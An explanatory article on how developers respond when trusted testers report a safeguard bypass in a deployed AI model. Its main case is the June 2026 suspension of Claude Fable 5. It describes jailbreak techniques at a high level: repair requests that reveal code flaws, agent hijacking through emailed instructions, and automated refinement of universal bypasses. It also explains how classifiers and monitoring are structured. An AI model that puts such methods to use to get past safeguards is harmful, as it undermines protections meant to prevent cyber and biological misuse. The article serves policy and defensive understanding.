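# Patching or withdrawing a deployed AI model after a trusted tester reports a safeguard bypass

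## Deployed models, their safeguards and the people who test them

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Suppose a trusted tester reports a way past one of those safeguards, with prompts that prove it, when the model is already public and people are using it for work. The company can keep serving the model unchanged while engineers study the report. It can also patch the safeguard with the model still running, restrict access to certain users or functions, or withdraw the model until it has a repair.

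Specialists use "jailbreak" and "bypass" interchangeably for such a way of prompting. The central case is Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, took offline three days later under a US export-control order and restored on 1 July. Much of the public detail about how its safeguards work comes from Anthropic's documents, and outside bodies have checked only parts of that account.

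### Hosted models and open weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights on machines that it or a cloud partner controls. Each request goes to those machines and passes through any filters the developer has put there before the user gets an answer. The developer can therefore change a filter for every user without anyone installing anything, whereas a maker of ordinary software has to publish a fix and wait, sometimes for years, for customers to apply it.

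Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch. The safeguard was aimed at people who wanted to use the model to develop rival frontier models, and in a narrow set of such cases the system would alter the request and steer the answer without telling the user. A commentary on the LessWrong forum, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, called this a serious mistake and described a strong public reaction. Anthropic replaced the hidden intervention with a visible switch to a weaker model, a change its *System Card* (2026) lists under 11 June. Anthropic suspended the whole model a day later.

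Cutting off some users can be harder than cutting off all of them. The June order barred foreign nationals from the model, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access through cloud partners adds a further complication. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider, not Anthropic, as the processor of customers' data on Amazon Bedrock and on one of the two Google Cloud versions of the service. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July but could give no date for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services.

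A developer that publishes its weights for download gives up nearly all of these options. Each copy runs on its owner's hardware, and the owner can remove the filters or retrain the model until it no longer refuses. The developer can delete the download page and release a successor with stronger safeguards, but it cannot recall the copies, so it has to decide whether to withhold the model before release. A tester's report after release can do little more than warn defenders and help improve the next model.

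A hosted model's abilities can also leak, though more slowly, through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs. The new model gains some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that distillation happens on an industrial scale and that newer defences cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Withdrawing the original model would not remove the data they already have.

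### The same model with and without its safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided against general release. The model's system card, which reports its test results, gives its large increase in capabilities as the reason. Anthropic instead offered the model to a limited set of organisations that defend important software. In June it released a successor in two forms with identical weights. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has new safeguards, while vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the safeguards as the only reason for the two names.

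Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform alike in sessions where no safeguard steps in, which made up more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data. On tests of cybersecurity skills such as exploit development (writing code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), however, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards pass such requests to that model. In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed the model below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

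Fable 5 is safe to offer the public only while its safeguards hold. The dangerous abilities remain in the weights, and a user who got completely past the filters would have something close to Mythos 5 without any vetting. The same bypass on a model without those abilities would gain an attacker very little. A bypass report on a model like Fable 5 therefore calls for a decision about whether to patch or withdraw it, while a report on a weaker model may only need to be recorded.

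Anthropic has kept the pairing in two later generations, 5.1 and 5.2, but the concern is starting to apply to other models too. One of the company's benchmarks tests a model on rediscovering 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 89.6% for that model and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, from a class that is meant to be less capable, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, which is higher than Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted organisations may use.

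### The layers of safeguards

Anthropic describes its protection as defence in depth: several imperfect safeguards, placed so that an attacker who defeats one still meets another.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, so no separate system has to run when a request comes in. Refusal training alone is weak against people who try to defeat it. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* describes an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without further protection and 4.4% of the time with a first generation of classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

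A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that examines requests and outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous, so an attacker has to get one prompt past two different systems. In the newer design that Anthropic describes, a probe that needs little compute monitors all traffic using the main model's internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes while working. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. Together, these checks add about 1% to the computing required. The Fable 5 classifiers, which Anthropic calls an extension of this work, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models.

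Cybersecurity is awkward territory for a filter, since defenders and attackers do many of the same things. In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
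| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

These limits change between versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users could now use the public model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Some output that would have counted as a bypass of Fable 5 is therefore allowed in its successor, so anyone reading a bypass report needs to know which version's rules it refers to.

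When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable fallback model answers instead of the main one, and the user sees a notice. The classifier's mistakes therefore do less harm, because a programmer whose harmless question is blocked still gets a competent reply. This works only if the fallback model is too weak to do the damage itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 was still sending blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had stronger Opus models by then.

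Access tiers serve legitimate users whom the classifiers would otherwise block. Security teams can apply to a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to a parallel one, and those who pass get a model with fewer blocks in their own field. Vetting partly replaces the filter for these users, but it cannot prevent misuse by someone who steals a vetted customer's login. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that, according to Anthropic, some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

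Monitoring examines many past requests together to find patterns that no single request would reveal. If each attempt independently had the 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 tries on average, which a script can make quickly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Espionage and extortion campaigns also tend to be detectable only across many requests. To catch such activity, Anthropic began to keep all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers with whom it had previously agreed to store nothing. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that the model has already given, but it can identify the account behind an attack and supply engineers with examples of a new technique.

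Customers disliked the retention rule, particularly banks, hospitals and law firms with strict confidentiality duties. Within three months Anthropic announced a replacement that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention. The real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. But by Anthropic's reasoning, an attack spread over many requests should be harder to detect on those accounts in the meantime.

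### Narrow and universal bypasses

A narrow bypass unblocks one specific behaviour. A universal bypass is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, so the user can treat the model as if it had no safeguards. The difference matters because someone carrying out a serious cyberattack has to survey the target, find a flaw, exploit it and then move through the network. A universal bypass of Fable 5 could help with all of these stages, while a narrow one may help with a single stage and leave the attacker to rely on their own skill or look for more bypasses for the rest.

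The line between universal and partial jailbreaks is not sharp. In an early public test of its classifiers, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew answers to all ten of a set of forbidden questions. A technique that drew answers to nine would not have counted, but it would still have been alarming. The same caution applies to the statements about Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic said that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not say whether the tests had found partial ones. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That is a good result, but it covers only single messages and published techniques,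 which a determined attacker would not use.

Anthropic says that no model is likely ever to be fully robust, and it expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. If that is right, developers cannot withdraw a model after every confirmed bypass, because no capable model would stay in service for long. Developers need to tell which reports are serious, and they rely heavily on the people who send the reports to help them do so.

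### The testers

The two government bodies that matter most here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic revised them in June. UK AISI does similar work for the British government. According to Anthropic, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief window before Fable 5's launch.

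Early access is valuable because the developer can respond to a flaw by delaying the launch, before the model is in public use. UK AISI has not always had that access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Help Net Security reported that it was a pre-release tester again in November, for the 5.2 models.

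Private testers include specialist firms, bug-bounty hunters and members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives vetted cyber defenders access to its Mythos models. Glasswing grew in June 2026 from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Some members have other ties to Anthropic. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass that preceded the June order, is a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud.

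## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad when Fable 5 came out. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho trace both steps to a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

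Relations between Anthropic and the government improved for a while in April, when the company worked with US security agencies on the first, restricted release of Mythos. Later in the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, that would get the model, and officials approved the list. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) takes much of this from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. So officials were already considering export controls when the bypass report reached Washington.

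### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found and written up a bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, according to Herrera and Nolan and to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Kahn (2026) wrote in *'Fix this code'* on 15 June that the date of Amazon's first contact with Anthropic was still unknown. That date would show how long Anthropic had to work on the problem before officials started calling.

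On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on another matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the bypass there, that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he spoke to Bessent the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered cyberattacks could damage the financial system.

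On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the model off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of calls with senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The calls were tense, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to the same Politico report, cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

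Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By 10pm Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, while its other models remained available.

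Anthropic chose to comply with the letter by shutting down both models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality. The letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* therefore overstates the order when it says the government had both models disabled worldwide.

That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. According to the statement, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It called the situation a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding.

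### What the Amazon researchers found

Broadly, Fable 5 declined to review flawed code for security problems but then helped to repair it, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could in principle use the repairs to locate the flaws.

The flaws were either already publicly known or ones the researchers had planted. The report therefore did not show Fable 5 finding new flaws in software that people rely on, the ability that had made Mythos alarming.

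When Anthropic described the report on 12 June, it wrote of a "potential" jailbreak that had identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities, and it did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it called the technique a method of bypassing the safeguards and acknowledged the exploit demonstration, but its view of the danger had not changed. It had tested less capable models on the same material and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

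If those results are right, this particular output gave an attacker nothing that cheaper tools would not have supplied. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders without the report could not repeat it. The comparison also covers only the examples in the report, so it does not show what the same technique would have drawn from Fable 5 on harder material, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that other models on the market do not pose the same risk because they do not exceed the capability level that Mythos has reached. That claim concerns the model as a whole, and Anthropic's tests don't really answer it.

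One outsider, Katie Moussouris, read the report in June after Anthropic gave it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She runs the security firm Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software vulnerabilities, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the behaviour was a bypass. She wrote that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that the requests worked because they were defensive. She thought that any attempt to block them would only make the model worse for defence.

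Her description differs from Anthropic's on one point. She wrote that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that test patches, whereas Anthropic says the model produced a demonstration of an exploit. The two accounts may well describe the same code, since a common way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge, and her reading is the most informed outside one from those weeks. But Anthropic picked her, and by her own account she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the document, so her peers could not check her reading. Part of her prediction has held up, as Anthropic later blocked the technique with a new classifier and admits that it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

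About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the startup Corridor, organised it, and the signatories came from companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. They addressed it to Lutnick and Cairncross, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could perform similar reviews. They said it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were catching up. They added that Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day.

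The letter shows what many practitioners thought of the order, but it is weak evidence about the report, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter's claim that Mythos-class models are not unique also goes further than Anthropic does, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

Asking Moussouris for help hurt Anthropic politically. A source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency whom Trump had fired, then made matters worse by praising her analysis. Kahn takes this to suggest that her involvement may have helped bring on the export controls. Axios' *They screwed us*, however, places the episode after the models went offline and describes it as worsening an existing conflict.

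### Nineteen days offline

On Saturday 13 June David Sacks gave the first detailed public account from the government's side, in a post on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the administration's AI and crypto czar and by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration had issued the controls reluctantly and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed, while senior technical staff flew to Washington.

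Other officials were harsher, or at least less consistent. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns about Fable 5. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the bypass could end the stand-off. Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with the earlier dispute over Pentagon contracts. Hegseth then connected the two, writing on X that his department had already thrown Anthropic out of its building and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Both men spoke on the record. Hegseth's post doesn't prove that the Pentagon dispute caused the order, but it makes Sacks's assurance less credible.

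The Commerce Department planned to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday 15 June. Axios also reported plans for meetings with the CIA and with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about how Anthropic would follow a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

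According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, it would explain the impasse, because Anthropic had said at launch that it could not promise this. Outside experts agreed. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times it was widely agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks in these models.

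The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Politicians in London and Paris saw the shutdown as a warning against relying on American models that the US government can switch off. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens.

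By Thursday 18 June, Politico had reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a joint framework for judging when a bypass is dangerous, and Anthropic's head of international business had told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return within days. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the department's legal authorities, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation for the order nearly a week after issuing it.

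Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. A limited number of known organisations is much easier to check than the general public, which may explain this order even if the worry was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The rest of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, including all the international ones, were still waiting on 30 June.

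The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Reuters broke the news, that Anthropic confirmed it within hours, and that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had been in force for 18 days, and the model had been unavailable for 19. The Next Web described the period as roughly three weeks, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described it as two.

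### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ on which day Jassy spoke to officials, what the two sides said to each other on 11 and 12 June, and the reasons for the order. The other main dates are not in dispute. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and it often reached the public second-hand. For instance, Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* credits the Wall Street Journal with an account of the final day very similar to the one IAPP credits to Politico.

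| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Amodei refuse to fix or withdraw the model? | Yes (Sacks, on record). Anthropic's position "at the outset" was to do nothing (unnamed source, Axios) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source, Axios) | Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent nearly 24 hours on persuasion (unnamed officials, Financial Express) | 90 minutes, and no earlier word of a national security threat (unnamed source, Nolan) | They spoke by phone before the letter arrived |
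| Did the government clear the launch? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order (unnamed officials, Axios) | It had explicit government approval (the company, Axios) | Nothing about the approval itself |
| Did a China-linked group have access? | There were suspicions that one had reached Mythos (one unnamed person, Semafor) | The White House did not raise this in the talks about Fable 5 (spokesperson, on record, Semafor) | The government had objected to one foreign company's access weeks earlier |

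Sacks made the claim of a refusal under his own name, which gives it some credibility. But he based the post on conversations with people inside and outside government and introduced his account as "what I believe to be true", so it is second-hand by his own description. The denial comes from a single unnamed source with an interest in making it.

The two versions may differ less than they seem to. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of problem would take weeks of research, and Anthropic's new classifier was not ready until the end of June. If a repair was impossible on the Friday, withdrawal was the only way to meet the demand that day. If Amodei offered to work on a fix but declined to take the model down in the meantime, officials could call that a refusal, and Anthropic could say in good faith that it had refused nothing. But no named participant has confirmed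 that he made such an offer, and the source who told Axios about Anthropic's initial position described a much flatter refusal.

The two claims about warning time probably refer to different things. The letter came at 5:21pm on Friday, so nearly 24 hours of persuasion would have to have started on Thursday evening, soon after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan say the administration approached Anthropic on Friday, which is too late for that. An unnamed official quoted by IAPP spoke only of "begging them for hours", which fits a Friday start.

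The 90 minutes seem to be the length of the final ultimatum, but the reports differ on when it began. Herrera and Nolan put the deadline before the letter, which would place the ultimatum in mid-afternoon. The Financial Times's source said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If that period began when the letter arrived, it ended shortly before 7pm, and the report that the models were down by 10pm does not show whether Anthropic met the deadline. On either reading, the company had hours at most between a formal demand and a binding order. The claim that Anthropic had no warning at all is weaker, because the White House says it had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over Mythos access. A source close to Anthropic denies that threat.

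Anthropic said in its statement that the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it didn't mention approval. The company used that word when speaking to Axios, and people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June, a week before the release. The Decoder interprets the officials' complaint as being that Anthropic didn't wait for a clearinghouse that the order was to set up. The review under the order was supposed to be voluntary, and according to the Financial Times the order contained no mechanism for stopping a release. So the agencies that tested the model could have approved it while officials elsewhere were annoyed that Anthropic hadn't waited. An administration official also complained that Anthropic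 knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, and had said so publicly at launch.

Reports differ on when Jassy spoke to officials and what he was concerned about. Herrera and Nolan and Axios say he spoke to Bessent on Thursday, while the Financial Times says he discussed the issue with officials on Friday. He may have done both. Axios describes his concern as being about Anthropic's models, the Financial Times says he raised worries about frontier models in general, and Herrera and Nolan say he raised both concerns in the same conversation. GeekWire describes him as one of several tech leaders who were reportedly in touch with officials about Anthropic's models. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, so it had money to lose from a shutdown. It is unclear whether Jassy expected one.

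It is also unclear who wanted the test. An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. That does not fit easily with the account that the bypass came up by chance on an unrelated call, although officials could have made a general request and still been surprised by the answer. Amazon said on the record that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, which neither confirms nor denies a request.

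The China claim changed as it spread. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti did not know which group it was or how the White House had learned of it. Nolan and Financial Express reported that the group had already used the bypass that Amazon found, which the updated version of Albergotti's article doesn't support. That would be far more serious, because an adversary would have been exploiting the hole in Fable 5 while the two sides argued about it.

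The group may be the telecom company from the access list. The White House told Axios that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had revoked. Other press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. If the group is this company, the suspicion was about Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use, and had little to do with Fable 5's safeguards. It could still have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when the Amazon report arrived, even if, as Anthropic said on the record, the White House did not bring up Chinese access in the talks.

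In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony suggests that other agencies did not formally check the government's technical case before the letter went out, although several senior officials from outside Commerce had been on the calls. It does not establish what Amodei said on those calls or how long he had to answer. Harris and Cho, writing for Congress after the controls had been lifted, say only that the department "reportedly"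 imposed them.

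## Who trusted testers are and whom they tell

David Sacks described the finder of the Fable 5 bypass as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon reasonably well. But "trusted tester" is not a formal status, and testers work under very different conditions. A government institute may have a version of the model with no safeguards, while a freelance researcher uses the same product as everyone else.

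### Five kinds of tester

The table shows the usual position of each kind of tester. Private contracts and programme rules set many of the details, so a particular tester may have more or less freedom than the table shows.

| Tester | Access | Duty to the developer | May it tell a government? | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Unreleased safeguards, models without safeguards, internal documents | Reports flaws privately under a voluntary agreement | It is part of one | Yes, and UK AISI often does |
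| Contracted red team | A test version of the product that shows how the classifiers react | Set by its contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Commercial partner | The public model, sometimes a version with fewer blocks | Set by commercial and programme agreements | Amazon did in June 2026 | Depends on those agreements |
| Bounty hunter | Usually the public product | Follows the programme's rules | Depends on the rules | Often only after a repair |
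| Independent researcher | The public product | Follows the terms of use | Yes | Yes, at some risk to the account |

OpenAI hired four private red teams to attack GPT-5.6, a family of models, and gave them access from 3 June 2026, before the public release on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the teams used a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the classifiers' decisions in real time and the written reasoning of the safety monitor, a second AI system that decides what to block. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found. It prefers firms it has worked with for several launches, because they already know its safeguards. Such firms also hope for the next contract, so they have little reason to complain in public about a poor repair.

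Bounty programmes are open to a much wider group. They bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's bounty programme received a report of ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT that attackers could exploit with commands hidden in an email. A spokesperson told The Record that the company welcomes such research.

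Independent researchers have no contract with the developer, so they can set a publication date themselves. In 2025 the security firm Tenable twice reminded OpenAI that it would soon publish a flaw in ChatGPT's web interface, and it set 14 July as the date. OpenAI replied on 11 July that it had put protections in place, according to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). OpenAI acted without such pressure after the security company Zenity reported a flaw on 4 June 2026 that let an attacker email instructions to a hidden AI agent. It accepted the finding within a day and had repaired the flaw by 8 June, Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek.

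Testing safeguards from an ordinary account is riskier because it looks like an attack. OpenAI may suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits together, and its systems cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI during their joint work in 2025. An independent tester would need a similar exemption or a safe harbour, which is a published promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find.

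Some independent testers post bypasses publicly instead of reporting them privately, so attackers learn of any real bypass as soon as the developer does. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained information already public, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. When a public claim like this is false, only the developer has the logs to prove it.

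### What the government institutes have found

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024). The US institute, since renamed CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk. UK AISI has its own partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and since 2024 the two institutes have had an agreement to test models jointly and share research findings.

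CAISI's best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access in July 2025 to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hostile content tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

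However, one business day is a poor benchmark for repairing a safeguard bypass. CAISI's attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can fix by correcting the code. To block a new way of prompting a model, a developer may have to train a new classifier and check how many harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was not ready until more than two weeks after Amazon's report.

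UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 was closer to the Fable 5 case. From May, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and continued through both releases that summer. OpenAI gave it access to prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the safety monitors' reasoning, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and trained some classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how long these fixes took. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal bypass and set off many alarms while developing it, so an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing it.

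Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, including several universal bypasses. One of these led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards, because patching that technique alone would not have removed the underlying weakness. The testers produced another with an automated system that improved a weaker bypass step by step. Anthropic gives no repair times either.

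Nearly all of this detail comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. The official American confirmation is a short notice from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, titled *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. So CAISI has endorsed the general account, but OpenAI is still the source for the one-day repair time.

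UK AISI had less encouraging results with GPT-5.6 in 2026, finding universal bypasses of its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as exploit development, with no apparent loss of skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI improved the system after UK AISI's reports, but the institute kept finding bypasses in the repaired versions. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific bypasses reported. OpenAI does not say whether UK AISI confirmed the last of those repairs, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar bypasses.

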